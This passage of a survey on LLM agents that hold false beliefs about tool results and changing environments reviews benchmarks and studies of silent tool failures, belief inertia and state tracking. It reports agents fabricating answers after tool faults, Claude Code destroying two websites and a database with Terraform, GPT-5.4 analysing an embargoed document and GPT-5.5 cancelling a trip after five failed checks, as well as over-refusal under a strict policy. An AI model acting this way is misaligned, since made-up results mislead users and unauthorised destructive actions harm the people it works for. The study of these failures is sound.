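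If the old script had created the junctions and the agent had read that script, the agent could have learned about them from its own history. Otherwise, it needed to check the file system with a command that identifies junctions. The Windows `dir` command labels them, so an ordinary listing of the folders that contained the junctions would have revealed the problem. A listing that follows junctions would have strengthened the false belief, much as the empty folder did in the Gemini CLI incident, because it shows the live files as if they were inside the mirror.

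The relevant fact was easier to find in another incident that Tom's Hardware reported. Claude Code was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers according to a written description. It issued a `destroy` command to clear the way for a fresh setup. The description also covered a second website, DataTalks.Club, so the command wiped both sites and a database holding 2.5 years of records. Amazon helped restore the data within about a day. If the agent thought it was clearing only one site, it could have corrected that belief by reading a file it already had.

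### Wrong results without an error message

A tool can also mislead an agent when nothing in the environment has changed. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, defines a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns a result that is incomplete or otherwise inadequate for the task, with no adequate disclosure of this to the agent or user. A minor limitation can then have serious effects. For example, if a database returns only its first 100 matches, an agent may report that there are 100 matches in total.

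*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) cites *Tools Fail* (2024), by Sun, Min, Chang and Bisk, as early evidence that agents miss silent tool errors.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured how much a missing error message matters by introducing faults into the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the right format. Even the lower figure probably overstates how often they detected the fault, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where there were none.

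Telling the agents to check after every call did not close the gap. Reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their non-reasoning versions, and although they changed their plans more often, they recovered no better. Reasoning did help in the file system with locks, where the history contained the answer, but more thought about a plausible wrong number may only produce a more elaborate plan based on it.

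*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that in 6% to 26% of runs with a fault, the agent confidently gave a specific answer that it had never obtained. The paper attributes these answers to the agent accepting the faulty data as soon as it arrived, before the agent had retried anything or drifted from its goal.

Accepting a plausible result can be reasonable. If a tool is right 99% of the time and its wrong values look like its right ones, nothing about a wrong value gives the agent extra reason to doubt it. Whether to check then depends on how much harm an error would do, which is little for a restaurant's opening hours and a lot for a bank transfer.

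Comparing agents on silent errors is difficult because they may reach the faulty tool at different points or never use it. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark of online shopping tasks, avoids this problem by inserting the wrong value at a fixed point in a recorded history. Every agent continues from the same place, and researchers can compare how it behaves when the history contains the wrong value, the correct value or a visible error.

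The best check depends on the fault. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) points out that testing whether an amount is positive or within a normal range won't reveal that a correct amount belongs to the wrong customer. The agent needs evidence that connects the amount to the right customer. Repeating the call works for a one-off fault, but a tool with a lasting fault will presumably give the same wrong answer.

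SilentGuard, the system introduced in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, looks for results that contradict one another, since a wrong count can look normal on its own. For example, the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't should equal the total. If a shop's database returns counts of 100 unpaid orders, 850 paid orders and 1,000 orders altogether, either at least one count is wrong or 50 orders have no payment status, which would make it a false alarm.

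In a test where a quarter of results were faulty, an agent using SilentGuard answered 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% without a guard. If the unguarded agent answered every task, SilentGuard cut wrong answers from about 25% of all tasks to 2%, but also cut correct answers from about 75% to 65%. That is worthwhile when wrong answers do serious harm. With a language-model judge that lacked the evidence SilentGuard uses, about 70% of answers were still wrong, though this figure apparently counts only tasks with a fault. Letting the judge block a result, rather than only advise against using it, made almost no difference.

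### Environments that change during the task

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope when something other than the agent changes the environment. It contains 227 tool-use tasks with hidden triggers. In one planned task, an agent has to send insulin to a clinic. After it dispatches a vehicle, an emergency order moves the clinic's closing time from 17:00 to 12:00 and the end of the delivery window from 17:00 to 10:00. The agent finds out only if it requests the clinic's opening hours again. It should then cancel the delivery and send a faster vehicle by a direct route.

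The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three runs. In the "impossible" tasks, the change leaves no way to succeed, so the agent should recognise this and tell the user.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 | 31 | 24 | 52 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 | 30 | 24 | 52 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 | 30 | 21 | 52 | 33.2 |
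| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37 | 28 | 16 | 63 | 32.2 |
| STT-Agent-4B | 29 | 20 | 14 | 64 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 11 | 11 | 30 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 13 | 7 | 7 | 12.9 |

STT-Arena comes closest of these benchmarks to testing whether an agent checks its environment again, because the agent can't learn the clinic's new hours by rereading what it has already seen. But the agent must also work out what happened and make a new plan, and the score doesn't separate these steps from noticing the change.

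Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts and found three common problems. Agents often kept following the old plan, for example by repeatedly trying a route that had become blocked. (This is belief inertia once the tool has reported the blockage.) They also misread the cause of a failure, for example by treating a new regulation as a technical fault. Some agents adapted their plan but never checked whether the new one had worked. One moved resources to where they were needed and then stopped, although the resources didn't cover the full demand.

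When the researchers removed the triggers from the tasks, all four models they compared did better, so the changes account for some of the difficulty. A language model generated the tasks, and faults in them may also account for some of the difficulty. In the insulin example, the original request is for delivery before 08:00, when the clinic opens, and the simulated user gives the new closing time as 10:00 instead of 12:00. Three people checked the final set, but they may not have caught every conflict.

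Hui and colleagues trained STT-Agent-4B, a small Qwen model, on similar tasks, which raised its score from 10.6% to 27.2%. Impossible tasks make up 13% of the benchmark but contributed 43% of this gain. The model may therefore have learned to recognise when a task is impossible, or just to give up more readily, as well as to adapt.

### Commands that stop doing what they did

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder et al., 2026) changes what the agent's commands do. The agent gets 28 commands with meaningless names such as `fn_x9` and has to discover what they do by trying them. It faces five tasks in a row, with up to 100 actions for each. In the version with *drift*, seven of the names swap functions between one task and the next, as might happen after a careless software update, and the agent is not told.

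The table shows the percentage of 20 episodes in which each model solved all five tasks. A *stale call* is a call to a name that drift has made invalid.

| Model | Real names | Meaningless names | Meaningless names with drift | Stale calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 90 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 0.93 |
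| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 2.38 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 95 | 55 | 25 | 3.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 45 | 0 | 1.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.83 |

Drift caused little of the fall that Toh and colleagues emphasise, from 93% to 3% average completion across 15 models. Meaningless names alone lowered the average to 32%, and adding drift lowered it to 23%. The average fell to 3% in a version that also made 15% of valid calls time out and required some tasks to be finished within ten actions. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode with drift, but none once the timeouts and action limit were added.

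The stale-call figures are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 made few stale calls partly because it gave up early in all its failed episodes. Some stale calls are unavoidable, because an agent can't discover that a name has changed without calling it. Each task needs four commands and a quarter of the names change, so on average one of the needed commands will have been renamed. Claude Sonnet 5's published average of 2.33 stale calls must cover only some of the 80 tasks that followed a change, because it made only 70 stale calls in total.

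After the first surprising result, the agent can often deduce the other changes. Suppose `fn_a` used to read files, `fn_b` listed folders and `fn_c` tested the network. The agent calls `fn_a` to read a file and gets a list of folders. `fn_b` used to do that, so it must now do something else, and the agent tries it next. `fn_b` now tests the network, which `fn_c` used to do, so the agent calls `fn_c`, which reads the file.

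Toh and colleagues call this *cycle tracing*. ScrambleToolBench tests both skills, since an agent needs a new observation to learn that something has moved and can then use its history to find where it went. With seven names in the cycle, tracing takes six extra calls, compared with an average of 14 for trying the other names at random. Not every task needs a command that has moved, so the expected number of extra calls is 4.25 per task, or 17 over the four changes in an episode.

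The models used far more. In successful episodes, drift raised the average number of actions from 81 to 152 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 116 to 194 for Claude Sonnet 5. One reason is that tracing requires a complete record of what each name used to do, and by the end of the first task these two models had successfully used only about 21 and 22 of the 28 commands. Trying the rest would have taken at most about 15 more calls, so completing the record would have saved more calls than it took.

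## Why contradicting observations often fail to correct the agent

An agent in a household game is looking for a knife. It walks to a table, and the game lists a knife among the items there. The agent then writes that it still needs to find a knife and searches elsewhere. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Seeing Isn't Believing* and call the behaviour *observational neglect*. The knife was in the latest observation, so the agent didn't need to check anything again or search a long history. Wang and colleagues attribute the behaviour to belief inertia, which means keeping a belief that an observation contradicts.

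### How far one observation should move a belief

Some persistence is reasonable. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a game in which a key normally opens a chest, but the rule may have changed so that another tool is needed. A failed attempt produces the observation "nothing" whatever the reason. Suppose the rule has changed with probability $\nu$, and the right tool fails anyway with probability $q$. If the key never works under a changed rule, an ideal player's suspicion after $k$ failures should be

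$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,q^k}$$

With $\nu$ at 5%, the ideal player's suspicion in this game rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three, which fits a $q$ of 20%. So an agent that tries the key a second time is not showing inertia. A list that includes a knife is stronger evidence than a failed key, because such a list would be very unlikely if there were no knife on the table.

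Agents can also give up a correct belief too easily. *ToolGate* (2026) examines 309 cases in which an agent had read an image correctly and then received a wrong result from a tool. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). This figure is rough because the model that labelled the cases changed its label on about a third of them when run again. The cases still show the risk of training an agent to trust every observation.

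### Asking the agent before and after it looks

To follow a belief through a single action, Wang and colleagues added a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as whether the key is in the box. They then compared the scores $\ell$ that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. Models may lean towards one answer because of a question's wording, so the researchers also asked the question with no history and subtracted the result:

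$$\beta(h_t, q) = \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(h_t, q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h_t, q)\big] - \big[\ell_{\text{yes}}(\varnothing, q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\varnothing, q)\big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $h_t$ the history and $\varnothing$ an empty history. Multiplying $\beta$ by $+1$ if the true answer is yes, and by $-1$ if it is no, gives a score that is positive when the belief is correct. Suppose a knife is on the table and the model scores "yes" at 2 and "no" at 5, a difference of −3. If the difference without any history is −1, the belief score is −2, so the model wrongly leans towards "no".

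In 100 sampled cases, the answer to the question matched the agent's next thought 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes".

Wang and colleagues then collected 100 cases of neglect in ALFWorld from agents that had learned by imitation or by reinforcement learning. The trained agents in their paper are small Qwen models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers asked about the neglected fact at three moments:

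| Moment | Belief score |
|---|---|
| Before the action | Near zero |
| After the action, before its result | Clearly negative |
| After its result | Slightly higher, but still negative |

This evidence suggests that the agent starts without a firm belief, forms a false one when it acts, and still holds it after reading the result.

However, the researchers chose these cases because the agent's reasoning had ignored the observation. The sample leaves out every case in which the agent corrected its false belief, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents do so ($r$ in the repair formula). The selection also nearly guarantees the result in the last row, because the answer to the question nearly always matches the agent's next thought, and in every chosen case that thought had ignored the observation.

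The middle row is more informative, but it has another possible explanation. Until the result arrives, the text doesn't mention a knife on the table. A model limited to yes or no may answer "no" for that reason, without expecting the table to be bare. To show that a false expectation leads the agent to neglect the observation, one would also need the scores from cases where the agent used it.

When Wang and colleagues cut the history to the last two turns, agents still ignored the contradicting observations in 95% of the cases, so a long history doesn't explain the neglect.

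### Telling the agent the true state

Wang and colleagues also tested whether correcting the belief would correct the behaviour. They reran the same cases with a description of the true state added after the observation. The belief scores became positive for both kinds of agent, and the agents completed more of the tasks.

This is causal evidence, because only the added text differed. It shows that the agents could do the tasks once they had the state in this form. It is weaker evidence that an earlier false belief had been blocking them. The added text repeated the fact, moved it to the end of the input and worded it as a conclusion, and it may have covered more of the state than the observation did. Any of these could help an agent that had overlooked the knife.

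### Estimate, verify, update

Wang and colleagues propose a method called *Estimate-Verify-Update* (EVU). Before choosing an action, the agent writes what it expected its last action to do, then whether the observation confirms or contradicts this, then a revised description of the state. The next turn starts from that description, the list of past actions and the text of the last turn, instead of the full history.

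The "estimate" is not a real prediction. In the researchers' formula for this step, the new observation is already among the inputs:

$$E_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid B_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

$B_{t-1}$ is the previous description of the state and $\pi_\theta$ is the model. The ALFWorld prompt also has the agent state what it expected to see and what it actually saw in the same one or two sentences. An agent could adjust its stated expectation to fit the result, which would hide the surprise the method is supposed to reveal.

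The table gives percentage success rates, first without EVU and then with it, on tasks in settings that didn't appear in training. VirtualHome is another simulator of household activities. ReAct is the common method in which a model writes a thought before each action. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Model and method | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, imitation | 20.1 → 33.6 | 8.0 → 25.6 | 11.2 → 24.8 |
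| Qwen2.5-3B, imitation | 50.7 → 56.7 | 20.0 → 34.4 | 13.7 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 70.8 → 79.1 | 24.8 → 36.0 | 52.8 → 70.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 42.3 → 47.6 | 7.2 → 12.8 | 46.0 → 52.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, ReAct | 47.6 → 49.8 | 12.8 → 13.6 | 57.8 → 60.9 |

The small models gained a lot. DeepSeek V3.2, a far larger model that learned EVU only from a prompt, gained 0.7 to 3.1 points across the six test sets when EVU was added to ReAct, or about one to five extra tasks in each. EVU helped DeepSeek more when it otherwise wrote no reasoning, but on ALFWorld and VirtualHome this only brought it to the level ReAct reached without EVU. A strong model that already reasons before acting seems to have little to gain from EVU's steps.

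Even for the small models, comparing beliefs with observations may not be the main cause of the improvement. Wang and colleagues also tested MEM1, another method that writes beliefs down. It condenses the history but makes no such comparison. MEM1 scored 64.9% on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks, against 70.8% for EVU. The EVU score matches the GRPO row in the table, so this test presumably used the same model. If so, MEM1 achieved about two thirds of the 18-point gain without any estimating or verifying.

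Wang and colleagues ruled out the explanation that EVU helps by making the model write more. With DeepSeek on ALFWorld, EVU solved 49.8% of tasks using 138 tokens of reasoning, while a prompt to reflect several times solved 46.3% using 153 tokens, though the difference is only about five tasks.

### Planted solutions that agents saw and left alone

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, studied a related failure in more realistic tasks. They put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, they put it in a file called `solution.sh` in the working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday tasks such as email through simulated apps, they added a command documented as returning the complete solution.

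An agent "saw" the solution if the file's name or the command's description appeared in its history. It "used" the solution if it then issued any command that referred to it, even one that only opened the file. The table gives percentages for a single attempt. The last column, derived from the other two, covers only runs in which the agent saw the solution. Command A is a Cohere model that the researchers trained further on terminal tasks.

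| Benchmark | Model | Saw it | Used it | Used it after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81 | 37 | 46 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 79 | 50 | 63 |
| | Command A | 80 | 50 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98 | 17 | 18 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 53 | 6 | 11 |
| | Command A | 94 | 15 | 16 |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 98 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| | Command A | 91 | 6 | 7 |

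Engländer and colleagues found that agents on SWE-Bench and AppWorld ignored the solution in most of the runs in which they discovered it. On Terminal-Bench, two of the three models used the solution in most such runs, so the paper's conclusion that agents usually ignore the solutions they discover does not hold for every benchmark.

The experiment tests whether agents act on useful information they weren't looking for, a tendency the researchers call *environmental curiosity*. The agents that passed over `solution.sh` didn't necessarily hold a false belief, since they may have known that the file existed. But an agent that lacks environmental curiosity would also tend to pass over unexpected evidence that its plan is based on a mistake.

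More reasoning helped on two of the benchmarks. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to medium to high increased the share of Terminal-Bench runs that used a solution after seeing it from 18% to 37% to 46%. On SWE-Bench, use rose from 0.8% to 17% of all runs, partly because the model saw the file more often. On AppWorld, use stayed near zero at every level.

Giving gpt-oss-120b a dedicated file editor as well as a command line raised its success rate on SWE-Bench but lowered its use of the solution from 17% to 11% in one agent program and from 16% to 8% in another. Engländer and colleagues suspect that the editor triggers a learned routine of editing straight away. The editor may also make bugs easier to fix, which gives the agent less reason to look for help. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

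The researchers trained one copy of Command A on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of terminal tasks. On AppWorld, the AppWorld-trained model solved more tasks in one attempt (44% against 35%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). It also used the solution less often on Terminal-Bench (41% against 50%), because it saw the file containing it less often. Once they had seen the file, both models used the solution about 63% of the time. Narrow training therefore reduced exploration on Terminal-Bench, with little sign that it made the agent worse at using what it found there.

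### Whether the solutions looked like cheating

An agent might leave a file called `solution.sh` alone because copying the answer seems dishonest. Developers try to train models not to exploit such shortcuts, so some of the neglect could be deliberate.

Engländer and colleagues tested whether agents didn't use the solution because they suspected a trap or preferred their own approach. They had GLM-4.7 read each agent's reasoning for three turns after each sighting of the solution and classify why the agent hadn't used it. GLM-4.7 found no cases in which the agent suspected a trap, and at most 4.9% of the agents in any group said they preferred their own approach. The classification had no category for agents that thought using the solution would be cheating, so the researchers did not test that explanation directly.

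The results still provide some evidence about whether agents avoided the file on principle. On SWE-Bench, more than 96% of the agents that saw the file without using it never mentioned it in their reasoning, so if they avoided it on principle, they didn't say so. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution but made no plan to look at it in 45% of such cases, which makes an unstated reluctance more plausible there.

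Changing the file's name is a better test of whether agents ignored the solution to avoid cheating. When the researchers put the solution in `README.md`, a name that doesn't suggest an answer key, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of Terminal-Bench runs, almost the same as the 37.1% for `solution.sh`. If the agent had been avoiding cheating, it should have used the neutrally named file more often. The researchers made no such comparison in AppWorld, where the command openly offered the answer and agents almost never used it, so avoidance of cheating could still explain the paper's most dramatic figures.

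In another test, gpt-oss-120b was prompted, when it first saw the file, to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant to the task. Use rose from 37% to 53%. With instructions to run the file, use rose to 95%. The second result shows that agents can use the solution, but it doesn't rule out that they otherwise avoid it as cheating, because the instruction also gave them permission.

Researchers could avoid the problem by planting a fact that no one could mistake for an answer key. For example, they could leave a note saying that the test server has moved to a new address, then count how many agents keep using the old one.

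### When tool outputs contradict the request

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop when the evidence gives them a reason to. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version with no problem, where the agent should act, and one with a single problem, where it should refuse or ask the user. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

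One of the eight kinds of problem is *conflicting evidence*. A tool's output may contradict the request, for example when the user mentions a meeting at 2 pm and the calendar shows 3 pm, or two tools may contradict each other. This was the hardest category, and the 17 models averaged 28%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best at 40%, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 37%, and GPT-5.1 did worst at 15%. The categories have only 30 to 39 pairs each, so small differences between models mean little. Scores were low mainly because models failed to stop when the evidence conflicted. They handled the version without a conflict correctly 43 percentage points more often than the version with one.

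Liu and colleagues then looked at three kinds of problem that an agent can discover only by using its tools: conflicting evidence, a broken tool, and a danger that appears partway through. In 1,637 runs with such a problem, agents stopped correctly in 63%. In 28%, the problem appeared in a tool's output and the agent proceeded anyway. In the remaining runs, the agent never came across the problem or acted too early to have seen it. The agent had therefore already received the evidence in 74% of the failures.

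Liu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to comply rather than a lack of awareness. The logs record that the text reached the model, but not how the model interpreted it. The individual cases differ, but in two of them it is hard to argue that the model missed the evidence. GPT-5.4 opened a document marked as confidential and embargoed, remarked on the label, and wrote an analysis of the contents anyway. In another task, the agent was supposed to cancel a trip only if a check of the traveller succeeded. GPT-5.5 ran the check five times, got an error every time and cancelled the trip anyway, while GPT-5 stopped after four errors and refused to cancel.

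Some of the failures are also debatable. In one task, location data put a user in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes, and the benchmark expected agents to reject the data as impossible for someone on foot. None of the models discussed for this task did so. Some suggested that the person was in transit, and the implied speed of about 42 km/h is ordinary for a car.

An agent can thus act against a correct belief, as Qwen3-8B did when it moved files it believed were locked. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in simple grid worlds and found that changes in an agent's beliefs did not consistently explain changes in its preferred action. They caution that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

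Instructions can change how readily an agent stops. Liu and colleagues added a strict policy to the prompt, instructing agents to check, among other things, that tool results didn't contradict the request, and to stop if they did. Across all eight categories, Gemini 3 Flash went from stopping correctly in 44% of the versions with a problem to 75%, while its score on the versions without one fell from 92% to 85%. Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, improved from 79% to 93% on the versions with a problem but fell from 76% to 56% on those without one, so its overall score got worse. Much of Gemini 3 Flash's original failure was therefore a tendency to carry on, which the policy partly reversed.

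### Which explanations have causal evidence

The best-supported explanation is that some bad results look like success. Researchers have tested this by changing a tool's response and measuring what the agent does next. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents often missed wrong values that came without an error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that after a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the response signalled the failure, and adding one sentence that named a failure state cut it about tenfold. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* likewise finds that the type of fault mattered more than the model. Agents invented answers in up to 38% of runs when the tool returned partial data, but tended to report the failure honestly when the tool refused outright.

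But this explanation covers only ambiguous observations, such as the empty folder in the Gemini CLI incident. The knife on the table and the five errors that GPT-5.5 received were unambiguous.

A second explanation is that agents never state what they expect, so they have nothing to compare with the result. The EVU experiments provide causal evidence for the method as a whole, but they cannot isolate the effect of stating an expectation, because the method also changes the record of the state and the length of the history. DeepSeek with ReAct gained little from the method, which suggests that stronger models lose little by not stating their expectations. Stating one would not have helped the Gemini agent, because it expected an empty folder.

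A third possible cause is habits from training. Engländer and colleagues argue that models learn from demonstrations in which the environment never contradicts the expert's plan, so they learn to look for particular information and disregard the rest. Their comparison of narrow and broad training is causal evidence that the choice of training tasks affects how agents explore and, on AppWorld, how often they use what they find, but it doesn't test whether the lack of contradictions causes the habit. They also trained agents on tasks in which files disappeared and came back partway through, and on tasks in which the agent had to recover from planted bad turns. Neither made agents more likely to use the solutions, so either the habit is hard to train away or it has another cause.

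One such cause might be that the agent imitates the text in its history. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why agents built on small models repeat a call that they have just seen fail. Its experiments keep the action the same and vary whether the response reports a failure, reports a success or contains no information. Error messages from real programs often quote the faulty line, so the agent's history contains the mistake twice. If past errors make new ones more likely, as they did in the running-total experiment, an error message that correctly reports a faulty command could also make the agent more likely to repeat it.

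## Keeping an explicit record of the state

Instead of working out the current state from its whole history at every step, an agent can keep a short record of the state and revise it after every action. The new record $m_{t+1}$ then depends only on the old record, the latest action and the observation that followed:

$$m_{t+1} = U(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

Suppose an agent is working with `sales.csv`, a backup copy of that file, and `total.txt`, which contains the sum of the sales figures. At step 9, the agent adds a row to `sales.csv` with a command that prints nothing.

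| Fact | Record before step 9 | Record after step 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rows in `sales.csv` | 10 (seen at step 4) | 11 (inferred from the command) |
| `backup.csv` matches `sales.csv` | yes (seen at step 6) | no (inferred from the command) |
| `total.txt` is correct | yes (seen at step 7) | probably not; check before use |
| `notes.txt` is in the working folder | yes (seen at step 4) | yes (seen at step 4) |

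The command named one file but affected three entries in the record. An agent with only its history would have to work out the other two effects later, when it opened the backup or the total.

An explicit record of the state can take three forms. The model can write it as ordinary text, as in Estimate-Verify-Update. It can also be a structured store of separate entries, which a language model proposes and a program then files, links and retires. Or a program outside the model can calculate the probability of every possible state and show the model the result.

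### Having a fact and using an old version of it

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) study assistants that have to remember facts over many conversations. They define *state drift* as a failure in which the model receives text containing the relevant fact but acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it. Better search can't fix this, because the system has already found the fact.

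A language model judged each wrong answer by a fixed procedure to separate state drift from other failures. If the correct fact was missing from the text, the judge classed the error as a retrieval failure. It then ruled out answers that missed the point of the question, were wrong only in format, or invented something when the model should have said it didn't know. It also ruled out answers that stated the current value but reasoned badly from it. It counted a remaining answer as drift if the answer matched an outdated or incomplete version of the fact.

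The table shows results for two existing benchmarks. LongMemEval contains questions about a user's past chats, and the version used here supplies all the relevant chats. MemoryArena has tasks that depend on one another across several sessions.

| Benchmark | Failures examined | State drift | Retrieval failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 36 | 44.4% | 0% |
| MemoryArena, shopping | 200 | 63.5% | 22.5% |
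| MemoryArena, search | 200 | 38.5% | 25.5% |
| MemoryArena, travel | 200 | 19.0% | 11.0% |

These are shares of failed questions. On LongMemEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions, and 16 of those failures were drift, so drift affected about 5% of all questions.

Many of the 16 cases also involved no change of state. In one of these, a user had discussed two fish tanks at length and mentioned once, in passing, a third they had set up for a friend's child. When asked how many tanks the user had, including the child's, the model answered two. It had overlooked one, much as models miscounted records scattered through a long passage. Ten of the 16 cases came from questions that combine several chats, and only two came from questions about updated facts. The LongMemEval result is therefore weaker evidence of outdated beliefs than the term "state drift" suggests.

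The judges agreed only moderately. On the LongMemEval failures, two passes by the same DeepSeek judge agreed 78% of the time about whether a failure was drift. Fan and colleagues report a chance-corrected score of 0.67 for this, but 78% agreement on a yes-or-no decision can't produce a score above about 0.58. A GPT-4o judge agreed with DeepSeek 69% of the time, for a score of 0.37. The 44.4% figure counts only failures that both models called drift. Two people who labelled a deliberately difficult sample of 12 failures found drift less often than the judge did, so Fan and colleagues treat the reported drift rates as upper limits.

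Fan and colleagues also tested whether reasoning would help, on 50 LongMemEval questions. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 84% to 76%. Reasoning fixed three wrong answers and made seven right ones wrong, a difference that chance could easily produce ($p = 0.34$). They conclude that a lack of reasoning does not cause drift, but the test is too small to show that, since the model had only eight wrong answers to fix.

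### A store that retires old facts

Fan and colleagues also built a benchmark, StateMemBench, in which they know exactly what changed. A program generates a series of events and calculates the right answer, and a language model turns the events into conversations. In one example, a project has 1,600 annotators and therefore needs 5 external ones. If the 1,600 later changes and a model repeats the 5 without recalculating it, the benchmark counts that answer as drift.

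The StateMem system keeps a structured store of facts. After each message, a language model extracts facts, records which ones depend on others, and marks any stored facts that the message has replaced. Ordinary software then keeps the replaced facts out of later answers and flags for rechecking every fact that depended on them.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem answered 36.3% of questions correctly, compared with 14.9% when the model read the full history and 20.5% for the best of the other methods, which searched the history for relevant passages. Most of the gain came from retiring replaced facts, which raised accuracy from 17.4% to 29.8%. Accuracy was slightly higher (37.3%) without flagging the dependent facts, partly because the software sometimes marked answers as doubtful when they were still right. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, StateMem scored 23.3%, barely above the best alternative's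 22.4%.

These models all answered with reasoning switched off, which may have hurt the full-history method most. The benchmark also tests for the mistakes StateMem was built to prevent. On the full LongMemEval, StateMem scored 65.6% with DeepSeek, no better than the full-history method's 66.6%.

A much simpler approach worked better. The model received the full transcript and the question, then wrote up to 250 words on how each relevant value had changed before answering. A comparison prompt of similar length asked for relevant information in general. On 60 StateMemBench scenarios, DeepSeek with the memory system Mem0 scored 28% without either prompt, 57% with the general prompt and 72% with the value-history prompt. Across six memory and search systems, and with both DeepSeek and Qwen, the value-history prompt beat the general one by 15 to 32 points. On LongMemEval, its advantage was 12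 to 25 points for Qwen but between −5 and +5 for DeepSeek.

Writing out a history of values is a kind of written reasoning, so the two results together suggest that what the model reasons about matters more than whether it reasons.

The method has a drawback for agents. The model writes the history after seeing the question, but an agent that updates its record as it works usually doesn't know the question yet. When a model wrote a 250-word summary without knowing the question, accuracy fell below that of the memory systems alone.

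### Calculating the probabilities outside the model

A yes-or-no record can't show how sure the agent should be. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a separate program to track this uncertainty. After every action, the program applies the standard belief update for POMDPs. The language model receives the resulting probabilities, but not the history, and chooses the next action.

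Their first test is a classic puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, opening the other costs 100, and listening costs 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose both doors are equally likely at first and the agent hears the tiger on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the update only has to correct for what the agent heard:

$$b(\text{left}) = \frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

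Opening the right-hand door now would earn $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$ points on average. If the agent listens again and hears the same side, the update starts from 0.85:

$$b(\text{left}) = \frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} \approx 0.97$$

Opening the door would now earn about 6.7 points on average, so the second sound is well worth its cost.

GPT-4o chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games with the engine. It did so in 32 of 40 games when it saw only the latest observation, and also in 32 of 40 when it kept a belief in its own words. Without the engine, it always opened a door on its first turn.

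The comparison with the written belief is weak because the model may hardly have been tracking anything in that condition. The measured belief stayed at 50–50, which is also the value the scoring software records when it can't find a probability in the text. The engine's score is uncertain too, because a second run with the same settings succeeded in only 21 of 25 games.

On a larger task, finding weaknesses in six simulated machines, the engine did not clearly raise the agent's score. The abstract describes six comparison methods, ten tests of individual components and a second language model. In the paper, Chattopadhayay and Halder explain that they could afford to run only two of the comparison methods and three of the component tests, all with GPT-4o.

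Both tasks test whether an agent collects enough evidence about a fixed fact. The tiger moves only after the agent opens a door, and the software for the six machines never changed their state. The experiments therefore don't test how well the engine follows a changing environment, as an agent must when it tracks files through a series of commands.

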